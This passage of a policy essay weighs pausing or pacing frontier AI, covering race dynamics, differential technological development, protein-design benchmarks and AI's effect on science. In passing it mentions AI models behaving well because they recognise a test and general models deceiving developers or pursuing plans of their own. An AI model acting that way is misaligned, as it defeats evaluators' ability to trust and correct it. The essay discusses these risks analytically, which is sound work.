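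Dave Karpf, a longtime critic of technology executives' manifestos, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse. But *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) points out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei proposed to slow it. The company was also preparing for an initial public offering (IPO) of its shares and boasting of a potential market of $30 trillion. Karpf adds in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that Amodei was very concerned about AI, yet "not concerned enough to delay the Anthropic IPO". Parekh reports that Anthropic's share price rose about 8 per cent in early trading after the November essay.

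Karpf also objects to Amodei's comparison of outside evaluators with the supervisors who work inside banks. Banks listen to supervisors because governments can punish banks that don't, and evaluators whom a company invites in have no such power behind them. Amodei's November proposals partly answer this objection, because they would let the government block a model.

His financial interest is a good reason to want outsiders to check his claims, but it isn't evidence of whether delay would make AI safer. Lifland and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who don't sell AI, want a much longer delay than he does.

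Amodei still rejects a pause by Anthropic or the United States alone. But on 6 December 2026, six days after calling a pause infeasible and undesirable, he wrote that if a truly global and verifiable pause included China, "then yes, we should do it". In the same post, quoted in International Business Times' *Top AI Companies Keep Urging Caution With Its Development* (2026), he says such a pause is very unlikely, and especially unlikely to last. He believes a global pause could give researchers at least an extra year or two, according to The Express Tribune's *Anthropic CEO says US should only pause AI development if China does* (2026).

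Much of his disagreement with supporters of a pause is therefore about what governments can achieve. One of his reasons against pausing, that AI will bring great benefits, also applies to a global pause, but he apparently thinks a year or two of safety work would be worth delaying those benefits.

### Time to adapt

Emma Pierson, a Berkeley computer scientist whom Amodei mentored when she started out in the field, finds herself hoping that new AI models will disappoint. Yet she has more reason than most people to want faster medicine. As she explained in *I'd Rather Risk Cancer Than See AI Move This Fast* (The Atlantic, June 2026), she carries a mutation that gives her a high risk of several cancers. By age 40, one in four women with the mutation has had breast cancer, twice the average woman's lifetime risk. Pierson was 35 and had just had her ovaries removed.

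She writes that she would cheer for more powerful AI if curing cancer were its only result. But she thinks society needs time to deal with its effects on jobs, inequality, surveillance, war and people's sense of meaning. She describes how Anthropic released a model called Fable 5 but, fearing that people would use it to make biological weapons, at first restricted its answers about biology so tightly that it was less useful for cancer research than weaker models. A couple of days later the government barred foreign nationals from using it, and Anthropic shut it down altogether.

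Pierson accepts a smaller loss than the title suggests, because she doubts that AI will cure cancer soon. She can also lower her risk with surgery, while the patient with motor neurone disease has no comparable option. She can accept the risk only for herself, and another woman with the same mutation, given the same facts, might want the models as soon as possible.

Pope Leo XIV urges governments, companies and individuals to slow technological development in *Magnifica Humanitas*, the first encyclical (a formal letter on Catholic teaching) of his papacy. He describes prudence in adopting AI as an "exercise of responsible care for the human family" (quoted in St. Louis Review's *‘Magnifica Humanitas’*). He is troubled that a few people are competing over the future of technology while most are "watching and waiting, observing from afar and merely hoping for the best" (quoted in Opus Dei's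 *“Magnifica Humanitas,” Pope Leo XIV’s first encyclical*, 2026). This complaint is about who takes part in the change, so it would apply even if the change were perfectly safe.

A society can adapt more easily to a slow change than to a fast one of the same size. If a town's mill closes over twenty years, older workers can retire and younger ones can learn other trades. If it closes in a month, the town loses the same number of jobs but has no time to prepare. Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, compares pacing to "flattening the curve". *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (Leicht, 2026) favours going faster when institutions can cope and slower when they can't. Amodei makes a similar point in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, comparing political institutions to Treebeard, the walking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello.

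Some changes may be hard to reverse even if everyone survives them. Reed's interview with Irving raises the possibility that machines could one day produce and consume everything, so that the economy no longer needed people. Governments and employers now have to take some account of people because they depend on people's work and taxes. If that dependence ended before people had secured their income and political influence another way, they might be unable to bargain for either afterwards.

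Delay gives institutions more time to adapt to AI, but they may not use it. A parliament that has ignored AI for two years may continue to ignore it if given two more. It may also learn more from a technology that people are using than from one it can only imagine. The need for time to adapt is therefore a stronger argument for gradual change than for a complete stop, during which institutions would have to prepare for models nobody had seen.

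Some people think regulating AI would be worse than the risks it is meant to reduce. Ben Thompson finds the idea of a national or global regulator for intelligence so off-putting that he would rather "roll the dice". He writes, "Surviving isn't everything; living freely counts for an awful lot as well" (quoted in Reece, 2026). How much freedom people would lose depends on the policy. A waiting period would restrict a handful of companies, while the draft treaty would apply to anyone with enough chips or a sufficiently good algorithm. Supporters of slower AI also care about freedom, since a clerk whose profession disappears within a year has little say in how she lives.

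### Rivals who keep going

The most common practical objection is that careful developers would slow down while others overtook them. In June 2026, Anthropic said in a statement reported by Dawn that a pause by one company "would change who the front-runner is" without creating the wider deliberation that is missing. Scher and colleagues agree that stopping alone achieves little. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. Anthropic also argues that democracies must lead in AI because the leaders can shape the rules that govern it.

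Carlsmith thinks people often misunderstand the race. They treat it as a prisoner's dilemma, a situation in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. But if AI might kill everyone, a country may have no wish to race against a rival that is holding back. He illustrates this with invented risks of extinction for two competing countries:

| What happens | Risk of extinction |
|---|---|
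| Your country builds superintelligence first | 50% |
| The rival builds it first | 60% |
| Neither rushes | 10% |

If the rival is going to rush, your country has a reason to rush too, since winning would lower the risk of extinction by ten percentage points and let your country shape the world afterwards. If the rival holds back, rushing would raise the risk by forty points. Your country would then have a 50 per cent chance of a world that it leads, compared with a 90 per cent chance of a world that both sides shape if it also held back. If extinction is given a value of zero, holding back is the better choice unless your country values the shared world at less than about 56 per cent of the world it leads.

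Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag together but will each settle for a hare if they expect the others to leave. Each country does best by doing what it expects the other to do. If leaders in both countries keep saying that the other will obviously race, they may cause a race.

Carlsmith acknowledges that his reply does not apply to a government that thinks the danger is imaginary, since that government will rush whatever its rival does. Two governments can settle into mutual restraint only if both take the danger seriously, so evidence about the risk matters to diplomacy as well as to safety.

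Supporters of slower AI propose different ways to reach that point. Lifland would pause AI research in the United States as soon as possible to show China that the country was serious, then try very hard to negotiate. If China were determined to race anyway, he would resume research as slowly as the United States could without losing. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who also wants a deal with China, told Rodriguez and Cox that AI projects should publish how they train their models. That would make secret racing harder, but it would also give away any lead the careful side had.

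Amodei would protect the lead over China and use part of it to work on safety. He expects that limits on chip exports, better security and a crackdown on distillation (training a model on the outputs of a better one) would slow China enough for democracies to slow down too. He also thinks China may slow itself a little, because AI threatens the Communist Party's political control. But by his own account, American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of China, so there may not be much time to use for safety.

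International restraint could also do harm even if it succeeded. Carlsmith mainly worries that it would concentrate power over AI in a few hands, or unwisely give ground to authoritarian governments. He still wants countries to be able to slow AI down if safety requires it, but he accepts that these dangers could sometimes outweigh a substantial remaining risk from AI.

### Safety research and stored-up computing power

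Amodei's reason for dismissing a pause in 2023 can also count against a pause now. If the models of 2023 were too weak for researchers to learn from them about those of 2026, today's may be too weak for researchers to learn from them about superintelligence. A long pause might leave safety researchers studying the wrong thing.

Amodei can reply that today's models already show some of the faults that people fear in later ones, and that researchers have barely begun to study them. He compares the models to "an almost endless gold mine" of insight. Pacing would also let researchers study each new generation before the next one arrives. Under Anthropic's 14-day rule, for example, safety and security staff can use a new model while other researchers wait. Supporters of a full halt have a harder task because their rules must stop more capable models while still allowing useful alignment research.

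Neither reply helps if the worst problems appear only in systems too capable to contain. Researchers would then need theories to predict such problems, and extra time would be valuable mainly for developing those theories.

A pause could also make later progress more abrupt. Suppose the computing power available for the largest training run doubles every year, and governments stop large runs for five years while factories keep making chips. When the pause ends, a company could train a model with 32 times as much computing power as the last one. People would then face in one step the changes they might otherwise have met in five, even though the pause was meant to give them time to adapt. Leicht thinks that halting AI and restarting later from a worse position would be a blunder.

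Governments could avoid much of this by raising the limit gradually instead of lifting it all at once. They could also slow chip production, or restrict research on algorithms as the draft treaty does. All of these measures require the rules to outlast the pause. If the pause collapsed because one country broke it, nobody could arrange a gradual restart.

### How likely is a catastrophe?

The argument from irreversibility is much weaker if the danger is tiny. In the earlier example, waiting five years for a reliable answer loses 5 points, so it is worthwhile only if the chance of catastrophe is above about 1 per cent. Every version of the argument has such a threshold, though this one depends on invented numbers.

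Scher and colleagues collect estimates of the risk from AI, most of them far above 1 per cent. They say many experts put the chance that AI will cause human extinction at around 10 per cent. In 2023 Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited living scientists, gave a 20 per cent probability that AI "turns out catastrophic". Amodei has put the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe at 10 to 25 per cent. In a 2023 survey of researchers from leading AI conferences, 38 per cent gave at least a 10 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, if AI comes to outperform humans at every task.

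These figures measure different things. A catastrophe for civilisation could leave billions of people alive, and the survey's respondents estimated what would happen if AI surpassed humans, not how likely it was to do so. Most of them gave less than 10 per cent. There are no past cases to count, so all the estimates are best read as a record of how worried informed people are.

An AI system can do great damage without matching people at everything, just as a computer virus can. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI, doubts that systems built on language models will ever rival human intelligence and has compared them to a cat, To Vima reports. That comparison is less convincing now that such systems write most of the code at the major AI companies.

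Other sceptics, including the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa, doubt that AI is about to improve itself out of control. In Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, Giansiracusa says that the growing share of code that AI writes shows that it is helpful, and that progress might or might not speed up. Mark Riedl, a computing professor at the Georgia Institute of Technology, accuses the big companies of jumping on a "hype train". Amodei wrote in September that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. If he is right, progress is speeding up, which Giansiracusa left open, but that doesn't by itself show that people will lose control.

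Carlsmith asks sceptics to consider what they would want if they changed their minds. If they admit that in some realistic situations humanity would survive only by slowing AI development, but still oppose any means of doing so, he argues, their plan for those situations is "to die". He therefore favours building the capacity to slow down now, even for people who don't yet want to use it. A sceptic who puts the risk at 0.1 per cent could reasonably agree to that if it took little money or effort, while still refusing a five-year halt.

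### What would show that delay buys safety

Companies can easily report what they did with extra time. Parekh reports that Anthropic has found and fixed over 18,000 security problems in its own systems, with its models doing much of the searching. This is good evidence that effort can improve computer security, but much weaker evidence that it can improve alignment, where there is no agreed list of faults to work through.

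Researchers could test the claim more directly by giving several teams the same model and different amounts of time to make it safer. Independent evaluators would then test each version in situations the teams hadn't seen. If the teams with six months produced much safer models than those with six weeks, the extra time would have helped. If nearly all the improvement came in the first few weeks, a short delay would still be useful, but a long one would be harder to defend.

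The improvement would also have to hold in more capable models. If a method made today's model honest but failed on its successor, that would support pacing each generation separately, but give little reason to think that a single long pause could solve the problem. Evaluators would have to account for the possibility that a model behaves well because it recognises a test. Unannounced checks during ordinary use would help, as would records of serious incidents for each model, if companies had to disclose them.

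Before developers train a new model, safety teams could also write down which faults they expect it to have and how serious these will be. Outside evaluators with employee-level access could keep the predictions and compare them with what happened. If teams that had more time made better predictions, delay would be improving their understanding as well as letting them fix more faults. If an extra year of work didn't improve their predictions, that would be evidence against another year of the same kind of work.

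## Speeding up some technologies and holding back others

Several writers favour differential development, which means speeding up protective technologies and holding back dangerous ones. They reject the assumption behind most arguments for speed or delay that progress has a single pace. A government that slowed frontier AI, for example, could still spend more on vaccine factories, air filters and secure software.

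Bostrom proposed the idea in 2002 as "differential technological development". He doubts that humanity can give up a useful technology forever, because somebody will probably build it eventually if research continues. But people can influence the order in which technologies arrive. A vaccine that exists before an engineered virus escapes will save more people than one that arrives a year later. Similarly, Nielsen points out that the danger from long-range missiles depends on whether countries already have an effective shield when the missiles spread.

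Bostrom puts humanity's survival first. He would hurry technologies that reduce existential risk and delay those that increase it, even if the delayed ones would have made people richer sooner. A cure for motor neurone disease wouldn't reduce existential risk, so his rule wouldn't give it special priority, but it wouldn't be a reason to delay the cure either.

### When knowledge makes harm cheaper

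Differential development responds to the worry that scientific progress in general lets small groups do more harm as well as more good. Nielsen recalls Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese doomsday cult that in the 1980s and 1990s sought weapons to kill nearly everyone. It failed, but he thinks developing such weapons is probably far easier today.

Nielsen asks whether anyone will ever discover a "recipe for ruin", a simple and cheap method by which a few people with ordinary education and resources could do catastrophic damage to humanity. Nobody knows of one now. He expects people to find some eventually if discovery continues under present institutions, and he thinks superintelligence would make this happen sooner. He points out how implausible the atomic bomb once seemed. Admiral William Leahy, who had taught physics and knew the American navy's explosives well, said it would never go off. His mistake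 shows that experts can overlook a terrible possibility, but it is weaker evidence that a cheap recipe exists, since the bomb took a vast government project.

Bostrom made the worry more precise in 2019 with his vulnerable world hypothesis. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial technologies, grey ones have mixed effects, and a black one by default destroys the civilisation that draws it. Humanity hasn't drawn a black ball yet, which Bostrom attributes more to luck than to care. He argues that if nuclear bombs had needed only household materials, civilisation might not have survived their discovery.

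The hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, governments can't reliably prevent individuals from doing things that nearly everyone condemns, the world can't reliably solve its problems of global cooperation, and people's motives vary widely. Devastation here means harm at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global output that lasts over a decade.

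People's motives vary, and in a large population some people are likely to have even very rare ones. If anyone could make a city-destroying weapon at home, and only one person in a hundred million wanted to, there would be 80 such people in the world, and the police would have to stop all of them.

Bostrom doesn't claim to know that the hypothesis is true. The main objection is to the remedies it seems to call for, especially much stronger policing and global government. He imagines a world in which everyone wears a "freedom tag" that continuously uploads video and audio for machines to interpret. Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, rejects this approach in *d/acc* (Buterin, 2025) because central authorities are often the source of the risk. He writes that governments funded research that may have started the COVID pandemic, and that the World Health Organization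 took years to acknowledge that the virus was airborne. A tyranny that used the tags to make itself permanent could also be an existential catastrophe.

That is a strong objection to the tags, but it doesn't show that the hypothesis is false. Someone can believe in black balls and still think universal surveillance is worse than the risk of drawing one. Defences might also make a dangerous discovery harmless. Nielsen accepts this for many cases but warns of recipes that would be almost impossible to defend against, whatever else people had built. The only protection against those may be to avoid the research that leads to them.

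### Wisdom before power

Brian Tomasik, who writes about how to reduce suffering, applied the idea to ways of thinking as well as inventions. In *Differential Intellectual Progress as a Positive-Sum Project* (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2013), he worries that powerful tools, especially AI, will arrive before societies have worked out how to use them. He would speed up social science most, along with philosophy and institutions that help rivals cooperate. He would slow down progress in computer hardware and attempts to build conscious machines. He suspects that faster technology in general does more harm than good, with many exceptions.

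Some of his reasons for holding back hardware come from Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. Faster chips could bring general AI sooner and let more groups compete to build it. They could also build up spare computing power, so AI would advance abruptly once somebody found the right software.

Tomasik asks readers to imagine that technology had advanced so fast in the Middle Ages that people came close to building general AI. Their institutions would have improved quickly too, but they would have had to make decisions about AI without centuries of further experience. This assumes that wisdom comes largely with time. Tomasik acknowledges that it also comes with wealth, which can encourage democracy and trade. The question is therefore whether the world gains more wisdom for each step in technological power when the steps come slowly. He suspects that it does, but he offers no measurements,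 only an analogy with crystals, which have fewer defects when they grow slowly. He also relays a warning that a cold war could slow the economy while speeding up military research, so slower growth wouldn't necessarily mean slower AI.

Tomasik thinks greater wisdom would help people with almost any set of values, because they could bargain instead of racing each other. But he gives an exception involving shelters that help civilisation survive a disaster. Most people would call these a protective technology. Tomasik thinks people whose main aim is to reduce suffering should probably oppose them, because the survivors might go on to colonise space and spread suffering there. If ten people support shelters for every one who opposes them, educating everyone could increase the support far more than the opposition. So people could sincerely agree to put protection first and still disagree about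 what to protect.

### Defence without a central authority

Buterin wants to protect freedom as well as lives. In 2023 he proposed "d/acc", where "acc" stands for acceleration and "d" can stand for defensive, decentralised, democratic or differential. He would speed up technologies that make it easier to defend than to attack, provided they don't give more power to a central authority. His examples include vaccines that anyone can make from published instructions, clean indoor air, and cryptography that lets people prove a fact without revealing their private data. Ethereum, which he co-founded, uses such cryptography, so he has an interest in that example.

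He illustrates the result with a pandemic in 2042. Air filters have already slowed the virus, pocket testers beep when it is in the room, and a vaccine that any modern hospital could make is weeks away. About 60 per cent of people wear masks when the testers beep and stay at home if infected, and the disease is gone within two months.

For AI, Buterin wants tools that respond closely to their users, which he calls "mecha suits for the human mind", rather than highly autonomous agents. The swarm that alarmed Amodei was a highly autonomous system. Buterin opposes slowing technology as a whole, partly because delay does so much harm and partly because whoever cheats gets ahead. He concedes that restraint can work for a time, as it has with nuclear weapons.

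He took especially seriously the criticism that superintelligence might be only a few years away, which may leave no time to build all these defences first. He would start with legal liability for the harm AI does, possibly including liability for owners of equipment that an AI system takes over, which would give them a reason to secure it. If he became convinced that liability wasn't enough, he would want the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two. One method would be to build industrial AI chips that stop working unless three international bodies approve their use every week. The bodies could not let one company continue while stopping another. Even so, they would hold a lot of the central power he distrusts, and the proposal shows how much his approach depends on having time to build the defences.

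Nielsen, who is also uneasy about slowing technology, admires Buterin's proposal but objects that it doesn't specify how to change the market, even though Buterin says the pursuit of profit won't by itself produce the right technologies. Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism*, suggests treating safety as a public good, which benefits people whether or not they pay for it. A company that cleans the air in a railway station protects thousands of passengers who pay it nothing, so it has too little reason to clean it. Governments could pay for such protection, or charge for creating danger, as some charge for carbon emissions.

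Nielsen is also more willing to count giving up a technology as progress. People have abandoned or restricted asbestos and the gases that damaged the ozone layer, even though large industries profited from them. But the damage from these products was gradual enough for people to notice it and change course, and nobody could learn about a recipe for ruin that way.

Entrepreneur First, which helps people found technology start-ups, launched a programme for defensive acceleration, according to 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice charity that interviewed Buterin.

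### Medicine from specialised AI

The patient's government could try to follow this approach by paying for specialised AI that discovers drugs while holding general-purpose frontier models at roughly their present level. Ralston believes specialised models would be enough, but that depends on how much of the work needs a more capable general model.

Protein design is a good test. Many drugs work by attaching to a particular protein in the body, and researchers can design a small new protein, called a binder, to do this. Specialised models could help design binders before general models could.

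In August 2026, Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* reported that its general models had designed binders for 14 of 15 targets. Between 22 and 35 per cent of the individual designs bound. But Claude did this by running specialised models that were already openly available, as Horsman (2026) points out in *Claude Definitely Didn't Solve Protein Design. That's Kind of the Point*. Anthropic had also given Claude about 30,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) of instructions on how to run such a project. In *Anthropic has not solved the peptide-binder design problem*, Wilke (2026) credits the high success rate mainly to ESMFold2, a new specialised model that Claude used to score its designs. The instructions specified ESMFold2, so Claude didn't have to discover that it was the best choice.

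OpenAI went further in November. Its *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* describes models that design proteins by reasoning and writing ordinary code. GPT-6.2 devised the shapes of small proteins, each meant to bind to one of five targets, and a partner laboratory tested 322 designs. *OpenAI Says GPT-6 Can Design Proteins* (Faisal, 2026) reports that 35 bound, including at least one for each target, though 18 were for the same target. Specialised models still worked out the amino-acid sequences that fold into those shapes and chose which designs to test.

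A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI称GPT-6可独立设计蛋白质结构，实验成功率仍落后于专用模型* (2026), compares these results with those of RFdiffusion, a specialised design model. Xinming Tu ran a different test in *Claude was trained on protein sequences at scale* (Tu, 2026). He gave models the beginnings of 668 little-studied proteins and asked for the next amino acid, then repeated the test with each protein's letters shuffled. The difference in accuracy measures how much a model knows about real proteins. Together, the results give neither kind of model a clear lead:

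| Task | General model | Specialised model |
|---|---|---|
| Binders that worked in the laboratory | 10.9% (GPT-6.2, with specialised help) | 19% (RFdiffusion's original paper) |
| Designing a protein around a required feature, judged by computer | 43.7% (unreleased OpenAI model) | 27.8% (RFdiffusion) |
| Predicting how a small molecule fits into a protein | 93% (GPT-6.2) | 50% (DiffDock-L) |
| Predicting a protein's whole shape from its sequence, where 1 is perfect | 0.38 (OpenAI's best unreleased model) | 0.93 (ESMFold2) |
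| Predicting the next amino acid, gain over shuffled proteins | 45.1 points (Claude Fable 5.2) | 32.5 points (ProGen3-3B) |

The laboratory figures come from separate experiments, so comparing them is not a reliable way to rank the two models. Some of the specialised models are also no longer the newest; Claude had already used a later version of RFdiffusion in August. Binding is only an early step towards a medicine, and Faisal notes that OpenAI published no data on how strongly the proteins bind or whether they are toxic.

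General models may also owe some of their success to memory. OpenAI acknowledges this because the protein structures in some of its tests were already public, and Ouyang argues in *Frontier models fold proteins with recall, not reasoning* that these models predict shapes from memory. Simple memorisation can't explain all of Tu's results, since the latest Claude models also predicted 56 proteins that became public only after the models were trained. Tu concludes that Anthropic trained Claude on a large number of protein sequences, much as other developers train specialised models. He found no sign of this in GPT or Gemini.

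If Tu is right, Claude's skill at this task comes largely from its training data, and developers can train a specialised model on the same data. A small experiment also suggests that teaching a model biological skills can weaken its general ones. In *Calpha*, Liu, Shi and colleagues (2026) taught a general model to predict protein shapes with the help of a specialised component, and its score on a 350-question test of general knowledge and reasoning fell from 77.4 to 70.3 per cent.

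Most of the benefit in protein design would therefore probably survive a limit on new general models, at least at first. Researchers could keep improving the specialised models and use today's general models to run them. But the limit would have to exempt large specialised models. OpenAI found that larger versions of GPT-4b micro, its specialised protein model, trained on more data, performed predictably better. A limit based only on computing power could therefore hold back research the government wanted to fund.

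Specialised models may provide less of the benefit in the rest of medicine. Suppose, with invented figures, that a new drug takes twelve years: four to find out what goes wrong in the disease, two to design a molecule and six to test it. Specialised models that cut the design stage to three months would save 21 months. A general AI scientist that also cut the first stage to one year would save another three years. The specialised models would then provide only about 37 per cent of the time saved. For a patient with motor neurone disease, the share could be smaller still, because researchers don't know what causes most cases, and a well-designed molecule is of little use if it attaches to the wrong protein.

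If biologists already knew the right target and needed only a molecule, nearly all the benefit would remain. But general models are improving fast. Claude Opus 5, available in August, gained only 9.6 points in Tu's test, against 45.1 for Fable 5.2 in November. A longer limit might therefore lose more of the benefit.

### Telling protection from danger

John von Neumann, one of the founders of modern computing, doubted that anyone could sort technologies into those to speed up and those to hold back. In a 1955 essay that Nielsen quotes, he argued that dangerous techniques are usually closely related to useful ones, so nobody can "separate the lions from the lambs". In one well-known case, Australian scientists trying to control mouse plagues by making mice infertile accidentally created a much deadlier mouse virus. A committee approving the project as pest control would have had no obvious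 reason to expect this.

This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to sort all of science, but a government can do useful things without sorting all of it. Air filters can protect people from viruses that nobody has discovered yet, and it is hard to see how they could cause a pandemic. Protective technologies are often easier to identify than dangerous ones, which is a reason to begin with them. This approach doesn't help with a danger that no available defence can stop.

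General AI models are especially hard to classify as technologies to speed up or hold back because the same model can be used for good or harm. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* describes tests of an OpenAI model in mid-2026 with its filters against dangerous biological requests switched off. The model did better than any the testers had tried before on three of four tests of biological knowledge relevant to misuse. It was also very good at carrying out protein-design work. Developers can restrict who uses such abilities, but the restrictions also affect honest researchers, as when they made Fable 5 less useful for cancer research than weaker models.

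A specialised model that designs useful proteins might also help somebody design harmful ones. But it is much less likely than a general model to deceive its developers or pursue a plan of its own, so replacing general models with specialised ones addresses concerns about losing control better than concerns about misuse. A government worried about both would still need to control access to the specialised models.

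Somebody also has to decide which technologies to speed up and which to hold back, and Buterin has seen how unpopular holding things back can be. He advised a scheme called Gitcoin Grants, in which many small donations determined how a larger fund was shared among projects. When some of the money went to social-media influencers whom some people did not admire, he proposed letting people pay to reduce a project's funding as well as to increase it. Many participants hated the change. He concluded that groups without a central authority find it much harder to respond to harms than to support things they like.

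This may explain why d/acc offers much more guidance on what to build than on what to stop. Making companies liable for harm and charging them for the danger they create would reduce the need for a committee to decide which technologies to hold back, because companies would avoid some dangerous ones themselves to save money. But a court can award damages only after the harm, and no company could pay for the end of civilisation. Somebody would still have to decide in advance to block the most dangerous technologies, and would sometimes make the wrong decision.

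## What a slowdown would cost in science and medicine

A delay harms the patient with motor neurone disease only if AI would otherwise have helped her in time. The harm from a slowdown therefore depends on how much AI adds to research and how quickly research becomes treatment. By late 2026 AI had changed mathematics a great deal and was saving scientists in many fields several hours a week. It had done much less for the slowest parts of medicine, such as animal experiments and trials in patients.

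This evidence supports a wide range of estimates of how many lives a delay would lose. If AI would end all deaths, each year of delay would lose about 62 million lives. A one-year delay would then save more people alive today than it loses only if it lowered the chance that AI kills everyone by more than about 0.75 percentage points. Under less optimistic assumptions about medicine, that threshold falls to a tenth as much or lower.

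### What AI has added so far

Mathematics has gained the most from AI. Hall (2026) writes in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that mathematicians say AI has solved a few open problems in their field, while biologists and chemists say it is "still circling the parking lot". Mathematicians can check a proof against formal rules without a laboratory, but a biologist who predicts what a protein does still has to make the protein and test it in something living.

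Weather forecasters can also check predictions quickly, because the storm arrives within days. AFP reported in *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (November 2026) that Google DeepMind's three-day hurricane forecasts are on average as good as earlier models' two-day ones. People in a storm's path can benefit from the extra day right away.

Evidence about science as a whole comes mostly from surveys. In *AI in Science*, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain and analysed about 15 million interactions with Google's Gemini models. Nearly half the scientists used AI every day. On average they said it saved them nearly seven hours a week, most of which they put back into research. But among those who saved time, 89 per cent spent more than a tenth of it checking the AI's output, and 46 per cent spent more than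 a quarter.

Nobody timed these scientists, and Hall notes that the survey may include too many frequent AI users because it recruited people through online panels. Many of its authors work for Google, which sells AI. OpenAI has the same commercial interest in its own study, *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026), which examined over half a million messages from 1,819 academic scientists. Reading and writing accounted for more than half of the average scientist's use. The study's most striking figure is that 98 per cent expect AI to speed up discovery in their field, but this is a forecast by 250 people about a hypothetical discovery, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Survey Finds 97.6% of Respondents Expect AI to Speed Discovery* (2026).

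Direct measurements of discovery are rarer. Aidan Toner-Rodgers's study of AI in materials research is unusable because his university, MIT, announced that it had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data". An editor's note in Quanta Magazine's *What Happens When AI Starts To Ask the Questions?* (2025) reproduces the statement.

A physicist's account suggests why AI can save researchers time without adding proportionately to knowledge. In *Claude-shaped science*, Schwartz (2026) describes a toolkit for exact calculations that he built with Anthropic's model Claude. Claude found uses for it in ecology, population genetics and a dozen other fields, but many of the connections were correct but uninteresting. Schwartz had to bring in experts from those fields to steer the work towards questions that researchers there cared about.

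### More papers and more understanding

In *Could AI slow science?*, Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI can help individual scientists while harming science as a whole. They note that the yearly number of scientific papers has grown about 500-fold while progress has stayed flat or slowed. Universities reward researchers for publishing, so a tool that makes papers easier to write could lead to many more papers but few more discoveries. It could also leave reviewers with more errors to catch.

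But flat progress doesn't show that the extra papers were useless. If scientists make the easy discoveries first, they need more and more work to keep progress steady, as miners do when the coal near the surface is gone. In that case, research would slow down further without AI.

In *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (2024; published in *Nature* in 2026), Hao, Xu and colleagues searched 41.3 million papers from six natural sciences and used a language model to identify about 311,000 whose research used AI. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers a year as those who didn't, received almost five times as many citations and led their first projects 1.37 years sooner.

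Hao and colleagues measured breadth by representing each paper as a point in a mathematical space where papers on similar subjects lie close together. Batches of papers that used AI were spread 4.63 per cent less widely than batches that didn't. AI adoption was also associated with 22 per cent less engagement between scientists. The narrowing seems to occur because scientists who use AI concentrate on subjects where data are plentiful.

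These are associations, as *AI is great for scientists. Perhaps it's not so great for science* points out, and ambitious scientists may adopt AI sooner. Hao and colleagues found that the advantage remained when they compared scientists with similar early careers, which makes this explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out. Most of the AI in their data is also older than today's language models. The narrowing is small compared with the rise in output. If AI users write three times as many papers, any given number of those papers can cover a slightly narrower range while science as a whole covers a wider one.

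Other evidence suggests the opposite. *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (2026) links AI to more novel papers and more citations, though the result depends heavily on how scientists use it. Those who adapt AI to their own field's problems do especially well. Gamble (2026) reports in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* that most scientists in the Google survey described broader and more ambitious research agendas, yet about half also said AI encouraged safer projects in their own work. For example, a chemist might borrow a method from physics but apply it to the question most likely to yield a paper.

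The narrowing matters most for diseases that researchers have little data on. If AI draws scientists towards well-studied diseases, medicine could benefit greatly overall while patients with poorly understood diseases gain little.

### From an idea to a patient

A medicine begins as an idea about what goes wrong in a disease. Researchers test the idea in a laboratory and try a drug in patients. Then a regulator has to approve the drug, and it has to reach the people who need it. So far AI has shortened the first step far more than the others.

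Duraisamy (2025), in *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality*, uses Amdahl's law, a rule from computer design, to show how much the slow steps limit the overall gain. If a fraction *f* of the work becomes *S* times faster and the rest doesn't change, the whole becomes 1/(1 − *f* + *f*/*S*) times as fast. Doing 40 per cent of the work 90 times faster speeds up the whole by only about 65 per cent. In the earlier invented example, a drug took twelve years, six of them for testing. If AI cut the other six years to a month, the drug would still take just over six years.

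In the survey by Codreanu and colleagues, 44 per cent of scientists said their main bottleneck had moved to a later stage of research in the past two years. About 41 per cent said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25 per cent said it had shrunk. Codreanu told Gamble that the survey didn't measure how good those hypotheses were. How much the backlog harms patients depends on how many of them would lead to treatments.

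Robots could do some of the testing. But James Zou, a Stanford data scientist who builds automated laboratories, told Hall that they are mostly limited to some kinds of chemistry, that animal experiments are much harder to automate, and that the equipment can be extremely expensive. In *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)*, Blekhman attributes one AI drug company's faster work to how it reorganised its animal and laboratory testing, not to its AI. If he is right, a company could get some of the speed that people credit to AI without a new model.

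AI can still help where it can't do the physical work. *AI Scientists as Engines of Discovery* (2026) argues that AI can compare past results with competing hypotheses on a scale no person could match, and so improve the choice of the next experiment. This could matter even more in clinical trials, because about nine in ten drugs that enter them never win approval. If AI helped researchers choose better drugs, so that two in ten succeeded, the same hospitals running trials of the same length would produce twice as many medicines.

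Trials themselves are harder for AI to shorten. A trial that measures two-year survival has to follow patients for two years, though a very effective drug may show its benefit sooner. Regulators then usually need months to decide. AI could help them read an application faster, but it can't supply evidence that the trial didn't collect.

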